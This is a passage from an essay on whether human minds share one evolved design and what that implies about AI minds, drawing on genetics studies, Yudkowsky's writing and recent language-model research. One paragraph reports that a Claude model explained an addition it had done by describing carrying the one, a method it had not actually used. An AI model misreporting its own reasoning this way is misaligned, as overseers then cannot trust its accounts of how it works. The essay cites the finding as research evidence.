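The philosopher David Buller thinks that humans may nevertheless have inherited psychological types. In *Evolutionary Psychology*, he draws on a 1994 paper by the biologist David Sloan Wilson, and his main example is a marine crustacean with three kinds of male. Large males guard harems inside sponges, medium-sized ones get in by imitating females, and small ones slip past the large males. All three have equal reproductive success. Buller concludes that Tooby and Cosmides's argument must be mistaken, because it would rule out distinct types like these in every species that reproduces sexually.

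This overstates what Tooby and Cosmides claimed, since they allowed for genetic switches. Buller's criticism applies better to Yudkowsky.

Buller is more convincing when he attacks the comparison with anatomy. Humans share two eyes and a stomach with other primates and most other vertebrates, so evolution fixed these features long before humans existed. Mental mechanisms found only in humans would be far younger, and uniform organs do not guarantee uniform brain circuits. Without the comparison, the case for psychological unity depends more on the argument from recombination, which also applies to young mechanisms unless they are still spreading.

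Frequency-dependent selection could in principle maintain personality types. In a standard model from game theory, animals compete for food that adds 2 units of reproductive success, and losing a fight subtracts 10. An aggressive animal takes the food from a peaceful one, two peaceful animals share it, and two aggressive animals fight with even odds. Aggression does better than peacefulness while it is rare, and the two do equally well when 2/10, or 20 per cent, of the animals are aggressive. One animal in five might therefore be born aggressive, but the average result would be the same if all the animals had one design and each acted aggressively on one occasion in five. Evidence that aggression does better when rare would not show which of these had evolved.

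In 2007 the psychologists Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller proposed in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* that selection of this kind preserves differences in personality, because a trait such as boldness is an advantage in some surroundings and not in others. Later evidence counts against the idea. Selection that protects several alleles should tend to keep them common, but in 2012 Karin Verweij and colleagues reported in *Maintenance of Genetic Variation in Human Personality* that common alleles explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in personality among more than 8,000 people. They thought a constant supply of new, slightly harmful mutations was a better explanation.

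Distinct types may not require a switch. Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, simulated a species in which males may or may not court females and may or may not care for the young. For each trait, the effects of between 8 and 64 genes added up to a score, and males above a threshold had the trait. Distinct kinds of male persisted in much the same way whether the genes lay together in a supergene or were scattered across the chromosomes. The genes' effects simply add up in this model, so there is no interdependent machinery for recombination to break. People who seem to differ in kind could likewise have all the same parts but fall on different sides of a threshold.

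### Evolution since the Ice Age

Small changes can also have large effects. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, Kaj Sotala (2010) summarised *The 10,000 Year Explosion* for LessWrong readers. In the book, the physicist Gregory Cochran and the anthropologist Henry Harpending concede that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the last 50,000 years, but argue that minor changes can spread much faster and still alter the mind.

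Dogs are their most persuasive example. A border collie learns a new command after about 5 repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100, even though most breeds are no more than a couple of centuries old. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes from wild ones in forty years. Evolution can also remove a mechanism much faster than it can build one. For example, fish in dark caves lose their sight within a few thousand years.

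Buller adds that in the 400 human generations since the Ice Age, selection could modify the old mind rather than having to build a new one. When researchers moved guppies to places with fewer predators, the fish evolved within 18 generations to mature later and at a larger size.

Tooby and Cosmides can accept all this, since nobody has found a mental organ that collies have and bassets lack. But psychological unity is then a weaker claim than it sounds. If animals with the same mental organs can differ sixteenfold in how quickly they learn a command, sharing those organs does not by itself keep differences small.

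Cochran and Harpending's argument is weaker for humans. Breeders control which dogs mate over many generations, and no human population has been bred this way. Cochran and Harpending also cite a version of a brain-size gene that appeared about 37,000 years ago. In *The Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin Is Not Explained by Increased Intelligence* (2007), Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues tested more than 2,000 people and found no link between this version and intelligence. Some of them had been the first to report that selection favoured it. Cochran and Harpending also claimed that new mutations had recently been spreading about 100 times faster than in the distant past. In *Classic Selective Sweeps Were Rare in Recent Human Evolution* (2011), Ryan Hernandez and colleagues examined 179 human genomes and found few of the traces that such rapid spread should leave.

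Ancient DNA has since provided better support for the general idea of rapid change. In *Pervasive Findings of Directional Selection* (2024), Ali Akbari and colleagues compared 8,433 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia during the last 14,000 years with people living today. They found hundreds of places in the genome where selection had changed the frequency of an allele. Alleles now associated with higher intelligence scores had become more common. Sridharan and colleagues found that versions of the chromosome 17 region with an extra partial copy of one gene became about six times as common in Europe over 12,000 years.

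Nobody knows what the alleles linked to test scores did for a Bronze Age farmer, because researchers measured their effects in modern industrial societies. These findings also don't establish the book's claims about differences between living populations, for the reasons Kleman and colleagues give.

### Testing the idea on intelligence

If exceptionally clever people had a different mental design, high intelligence scores should run in families differently from ordinary ones. In 2015 Nicholas Shakeshaft and colleagues tested this in *Thinking Positively*, using the intelligence tests that 3 million Swedish men took at 18 for military service between 1968 and 2010. The men included 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. The researchers compared how similar relatives were at the top of the scale and across the whole range, and concluded that the same genetic and environmental factors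 affected both. The method would probably miss a design that only a handful of men had, but the result is good evidence against one that accounts for high intelligence in general.

A year later, Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues examined the other end of the scale in *Discontinuity in the Genetic and Environmental Causes of the Intellectual Disability Spectrum*, using data on about a million pairs of siblings. Siblings of people with mild intellectual disability had an average IQ of about 87, whereas siblings of people with severe disability averaged about 100, the same as the general population. Mild disability therefore looks like the low end of ordinary variation, while severe disability often has a separate cause that the sibling does not share, such as a new mutation or an injury. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the exception Yudkowsky made for mutations that disable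 part of the common design.

Other geneticists have looked for the alleles themselves, testing millions of places in the genome one at a time. In *Genome-wide Association Meta-analysis in 269,867 Individuals* (2018), Jeanne Savage and colleagues identified 205 regions linked to intelligence. In *Polygenic Prediction of Educational Attainment Within and Between Families* (2022), Aysu Okbay and colleagues studied educational attainment in about 3 million people and found 3,952 places with an effect. They also searched for places where two copies of an allele have more or less than twice the effect of one, and found none that passed their statistical test.

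A common switch with a large effect on intelligence should be easy to find in such samples. If one person in five had an allele that raised IQ by 15 points, or one standard deviation, that allele alone would explain 16 per cent of the variation (0.2 × 0.8 × 1²). Each of the common alleles that geneticists have found explains a tiny fraction of 1 per cent.

Some of the measured effects are smaller still when researchers compare siblings, who grow up in the same family but inherit different combinations of their parents' genes. In *Within-sibship Genome-wide Association Analyses Decrease Bias in Estimates of Direct Genetic Effects* (2022), Laurence Howe and colleagues compared 178,086 siblings and found that the estimates for both education and cognitive ability shrank. Okbay and colleagues likewise attributed only about half of their genetic score's association with education to the direct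 effects of people's own genes.

Rare alleles can have larger effects than common ones. In 2023, Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues studied 485,930 adults and identified eight genes in which rare variants have large effects on cognitive function (*The Impact of Rare Protein Coding Genetic Variation on Adult Cognitive Function*). Most of these variants damage the gene and lower performance, and their effects add to those of common alleles. Penke, Denissen and Miller had suggested in 2007 that everyone carries many slightly harmful mutations and that, because thinking depends on so many genes, intelligent people owe part of their advantage to having fewer faults in machinery that everyone has.

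All of this fits the idea that people differ in the tuning of shared machinery, but it cannot prove it. A genome-wide study detects only places where people differ, so it will never find a gene that everyone has in the same form, however much that gene contributes to thinking. We also can't tell from a list of small effects what they add up to in the brain. Some people might solve problems mainly with mental pictures and others mainly with words, with the sum of hundreds of small genetic effects deciding which, as in Flanagan and Alonzo's model. Geneticists would then find the same long list of small effects. Researchers would have to study how these people think to distinguish this case from differences in tuning.

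## What human likeness implies about AI minds

In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky argued from the similarity of human minds to a warning about artificial intelligence. The greatest danger, he wrote, is that people conclude too early that they understand AI. While humans were evolving, every powerful intelligence they met was another human, so they could predict others by imagining themselves in the same position. This works well between two minds with the same machinery. The human brain still produces a prediction when it considers an AI, even though the AI's machinery may be quite different.

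### Anthropomorphism

People attribute human traits to other things even when they know better. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in several places at once. Yet when these subjects retold stories in which God saved someone from drowning, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group read the stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. This habit of human readers is no evidence of how a real Uncomp would work.

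Yudkowsky also describes old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive and never asked whether an insect would. If challenged, the artist may answer that an advanced alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. This defence sounds neutral but depends on the human preference for soft skin, because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want a different taste.

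Yudkowsky makes a similar point about an AI that can rewrite its own code. Being able to change its goals does not give the AI a motive to do so, although people often assume it would discard the goals its makers gave it. Yudkowsky remarks that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder.

### The map of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed in 1984 that researchers study the structure of the space of possible minds. Yampolskiy (2014) summarises the proposal in *The Universe of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain how they do it, rather than divide the world into things with minds and things without. He expected the space to contain many discontinuities.

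Yudkowsky drew a map of the space of possible minds in 2006 and a more detailed one in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, which he published on 25 June 2008 as the sequel to his post on psychological unity. All humans fit into a tiny dot. Around it is a region of transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than people but would still be recognisable as people. A wider region holds the posthuman minds that transhumans might grow into, and the rest of the map holds every other possible mind. The space of minds is itself part of a larger space of optimization processes, Yudkowsky's term for systems that hit small targets in large search spaces. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the space of minds, because it produces eyes and wings without having a mind.

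In Yudkowsky's view, humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, which comes from their common gene pool. AIs have no gene pool, so he compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck, and says that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question.

Yudkowsky adds that two AIs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. Human and petunia cells both contain ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years, and two AIs need not share even that much. Phil Goetz objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias that ATP synthase is only a building block. *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu both contain the word "the", but this does not make *Hamlet* more like the menu than an English novel is like a Russian one. The objection does not affect the claim that the space of possible minds is very large, which Goetz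 accepted, but it does show that counting shared parts is a poor way to measure how alike two minds are. Yudkowsky's map of possible minds cannot measure this either, because it has no axes or scale, and the size of the human dot simply illustrates his opinion.

Another commenter asked where cats would go on the map, given that they have an amygdala and a cerebellum too. Cats and humans are alike because they inherited much of their brains from a common ancestor. The argument from recombination does not explain this likeness, because it applies only within a species. Minds can therefore resemble each other for reasons other than a shared gene pool.

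### Possible minds and the minds people build

If all eight billion humans share one inherited design, they are closer to a single example of an intelligent being than to eight billion independent ones. The fact that they are all capable of boredom and resentment is therefore weak evidence that any intelligent being would be. The unity of human minds removes this reason to expect AIs to resemble humans, but it does not establish that very alien minds are possible or that the AIs people build will be alien.

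Having one less reason to expect AI minds to resemble human minds is not a reason to expect them to differ. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and engineers put wings on aeroplanes, because all three have to fly through the same air. Whether AI minds resemble human ones depends on how people make them and how many good solutions exist to the problems that minds solve.

Yudkowsky supports the map with a counting argument about the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible specifications, so there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them. Each one is a chance for the claim that all minds have some property to be false, and for the claim that at least one mind has it to be true.

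These are chances only in a loose sense. Nearly all strings of a hundred letters are gibberish, but nobody opening a library book expects gibberish, because authors do not choose letters at random. Suppose that a share *f* of all designs is humanlike, and that developers are *k* times as likely to arrive at any given humanlike design as at any given alien one. The probability that they build a humanlike mind is then

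*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

If one design in a million is humanlike and developers choose at random (*k* = 1), the probability that they choose a humanlike design is one in a million. If *k* is ten million, it is about 91 per cent. *k* can't be inferred from the number of designs, because it depends on what developers do.

A large set of minds need not be varied. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one with a favourite number N, then a copy that prefers N + 1, and so on. These minds differ only in their favourite number, so they would not be alien to one another.

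The counting argument is more useful as a warning against claims about "all" minds or "none". Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, restates the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices and accepts that most minds might still share some property. If people dislike that property, they may be able to find a mind without it. Yudkowsky had already used this reasoning against pessimists who thought a friendly AI impossible. Their claim covers every possible mind, including human ones, and some humans are nice. He was equally dismissive of storytellers who announce that AIs will attack with robot armies or cure cancer. He thought the task was to choose a particular design and have good reason to predict that its effects would be good.

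### Common causes in today's models

Today's leading AI developers choose from a small part of the space of possible mind designs. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn to continue text. Developers train these models on much the same books and web pages, and most of the models use some version of one architecture, the transformer. The shared training data and architecture could make AIs resemble each other even though they have no gene pool.

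Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that different models are converging on the same representation of the world. They gave images to vision models and their captions to language models. For each image, they checked whether the two kinds of model treated the same other items as most similar to it. The overlap grew as the language models improved, although even the best pairs scored only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

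Later tests have partly supported the idea. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal representations into another's without any matched examples to learn from. This would hardly be possible if the two models organised language in unrelated ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that some standard measures make larger networks look more alike than they are. After they corrected for size, most of the overall convergence disappeared, though different models still tended to place the same items close together.

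The models' answers can be very similar too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Yudkowsky's warning that "AI" is not a natural class still holds for possible AIs, but it does not fit the language models of the 2020s well.

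AI models can resemble one another without resembling people, even though they learned from text that people wrote. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, points out that evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world among allies and rivals. Developers shape language models to imitate text, complete set tasks and win users' approval. An animal that fails at one vital task may die, but a model can be very bad at counting letters and still succeed commercially. Karpathy therefore regards language models as humanity's first contact with a non-animal intelligence, though he admits that their roots in human writing complicate the comparison.

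In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the argument from human text. They argue that a model can learn to predict what people say without becoming like them inside, much as an actor can learn to imitate drunks without getting drunk. The comparison shows that imitation does not require the same inner state, but it gives less support to the claim that the imitator must be alien, since the actor uses a human brain to perform.

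Research on the insides of models gives the reply some support. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that it must end in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, a method people learn at school but not the one it had used. People also explain their own thinking badly at times, so the mismatch by itself is weak evidence of an alien mind, and the unusual method is better evidence.

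### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to be strange in both respects, with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others. Their paper is a philosophical argument and contains no new measurements, but it draws on results from image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people cannot see.

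Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a program may be intelligent even if it mistakes a strawberry for a poodle, which a person would have to be very confused to do. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, they say, and nobody takes this as proof that humans are stupid.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a test by Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so it exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. It is still good evidence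 that models' weaknesses differ from ours.

IQ tests are a poor guide to AI because AI abilities are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models can score above the human average on these tests, but the correlations behind the g factor were found in humans and need not hold for a machine.

Yudkowsky had a different reason for keeping g out of discussions of AI. He compared it to a measure of "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The LessWrong entry *General intelligence* compares confusing g with general intelligence to trying to build the first aeroplane by studying a "Fly-Q" that ranks pigeons by how well they fly. The builder would learn little from the ranking and should ask how birds stay up at all.

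Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity, because there are many goals and environments and any formula for weighting them is arbitrary. If they are right, an AI that outperforms professors at one task but does no better than small children at everything else has no natural place on a single scale from stupid to clever. Yudkowsky's second inference from human likeness depends on such a scale.

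### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008), Yudkowsky put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence because their brains share a design, although in everyday life they seem to be at opposite ends. His diagram has mice and chimpanzees to their left and a long empty line to their right. When he showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he kept that part of the line for things like a brain the size of a planet. He admitted that he had got such examples from science fiction, which is not evidence.

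The diagram suggests that an AI might pass through the human range very quickly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrated this in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

This inference moves from a small difference in brain design to a short time in AI development. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, thinks that step is wrong. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may need only an afternoon's work on its fuel tank, but an inventor whose first home-made car has just reached two miles an hour may be two centuries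 from building a rocket car. Likewise, a dead person's brain is very similar to a living person's, but AI passed the dead person's level of ability long ago and did not then quickly overtake living people.

Harmful mutations keep arising, so people would differ in intelligence no matter how hard it was to design a better brain. This agrees with the genetic evidence that rare damaging variants lower cognitive performance. But Grace's argument also means that we can't infer from these differences that AI will cross the human range slowly. If human variation is weak evidence about the pace of AI, only AI's own track record can settle how fast that crossing will be.

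AI has sometimes taken decades to cross the range of human performance. Chess programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts (2020), and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years for Go. Checkers programs took about forty years to go from being able to challenge a respectable amateur to beating the second-highest-rated player ever, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Programs that detect eye damage from diabetes started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classification programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained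 human to that of a trained one.

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing when he first heard it. Grace's data, collected by 2017, showed slow progress, chiefly in chess and Go, and he found them convincing too. He considered several ways to reconcile the two, without settling on one. Perhaps people use their brains very inefficiently when they play chess, like a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer, so that she can do sums only by building a calculator out of blocks inside a game. Or programs might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. This fits the uneven abilities of language models, but he found it odd that the average should land in the human range so often. His most radical suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a gap about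 as large as the one between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. He knew, however, that brain size is a weak guide to intelligence.

Most of these cases involve narrow programs, but general-purpose language models have a different record in mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021, introduced a test made up of problems from school competitions. On a sample of 20 problems, a doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics scored 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. The best language models at the time scored about 7 per cent on the full test. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored about 95 per cent on a sample of the problems in September 2024. Models therefore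 covered most of the gap between the student and the medallist in little more than two years.

The Olympiad itself is much harder. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver medal, but took up to three days on some problems. In 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores a year later. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. AI systems therefore took two years to go from a silver medal to a perfect score, far less time than in chess but far more than Alexander's single day.

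Yudkowsky conceded part of the point in 2025, when he wrote on X that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the distance was still less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024. He also noted that he had won a bet on the subject. Both he and the researcher Paul Christiano had thought AI unlikely to win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, but Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16 per cent chance and Christiano less than 8 per cent.

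When readers asked what he was retracting, Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long it takes to get from one level to the other. He had not changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein. Chess and Go give him some support on that point, at least for narrow skills. *The road from human level to superintelligent AI* points out that programs in both games took decades to match the best players, but only years more to become far stronger.
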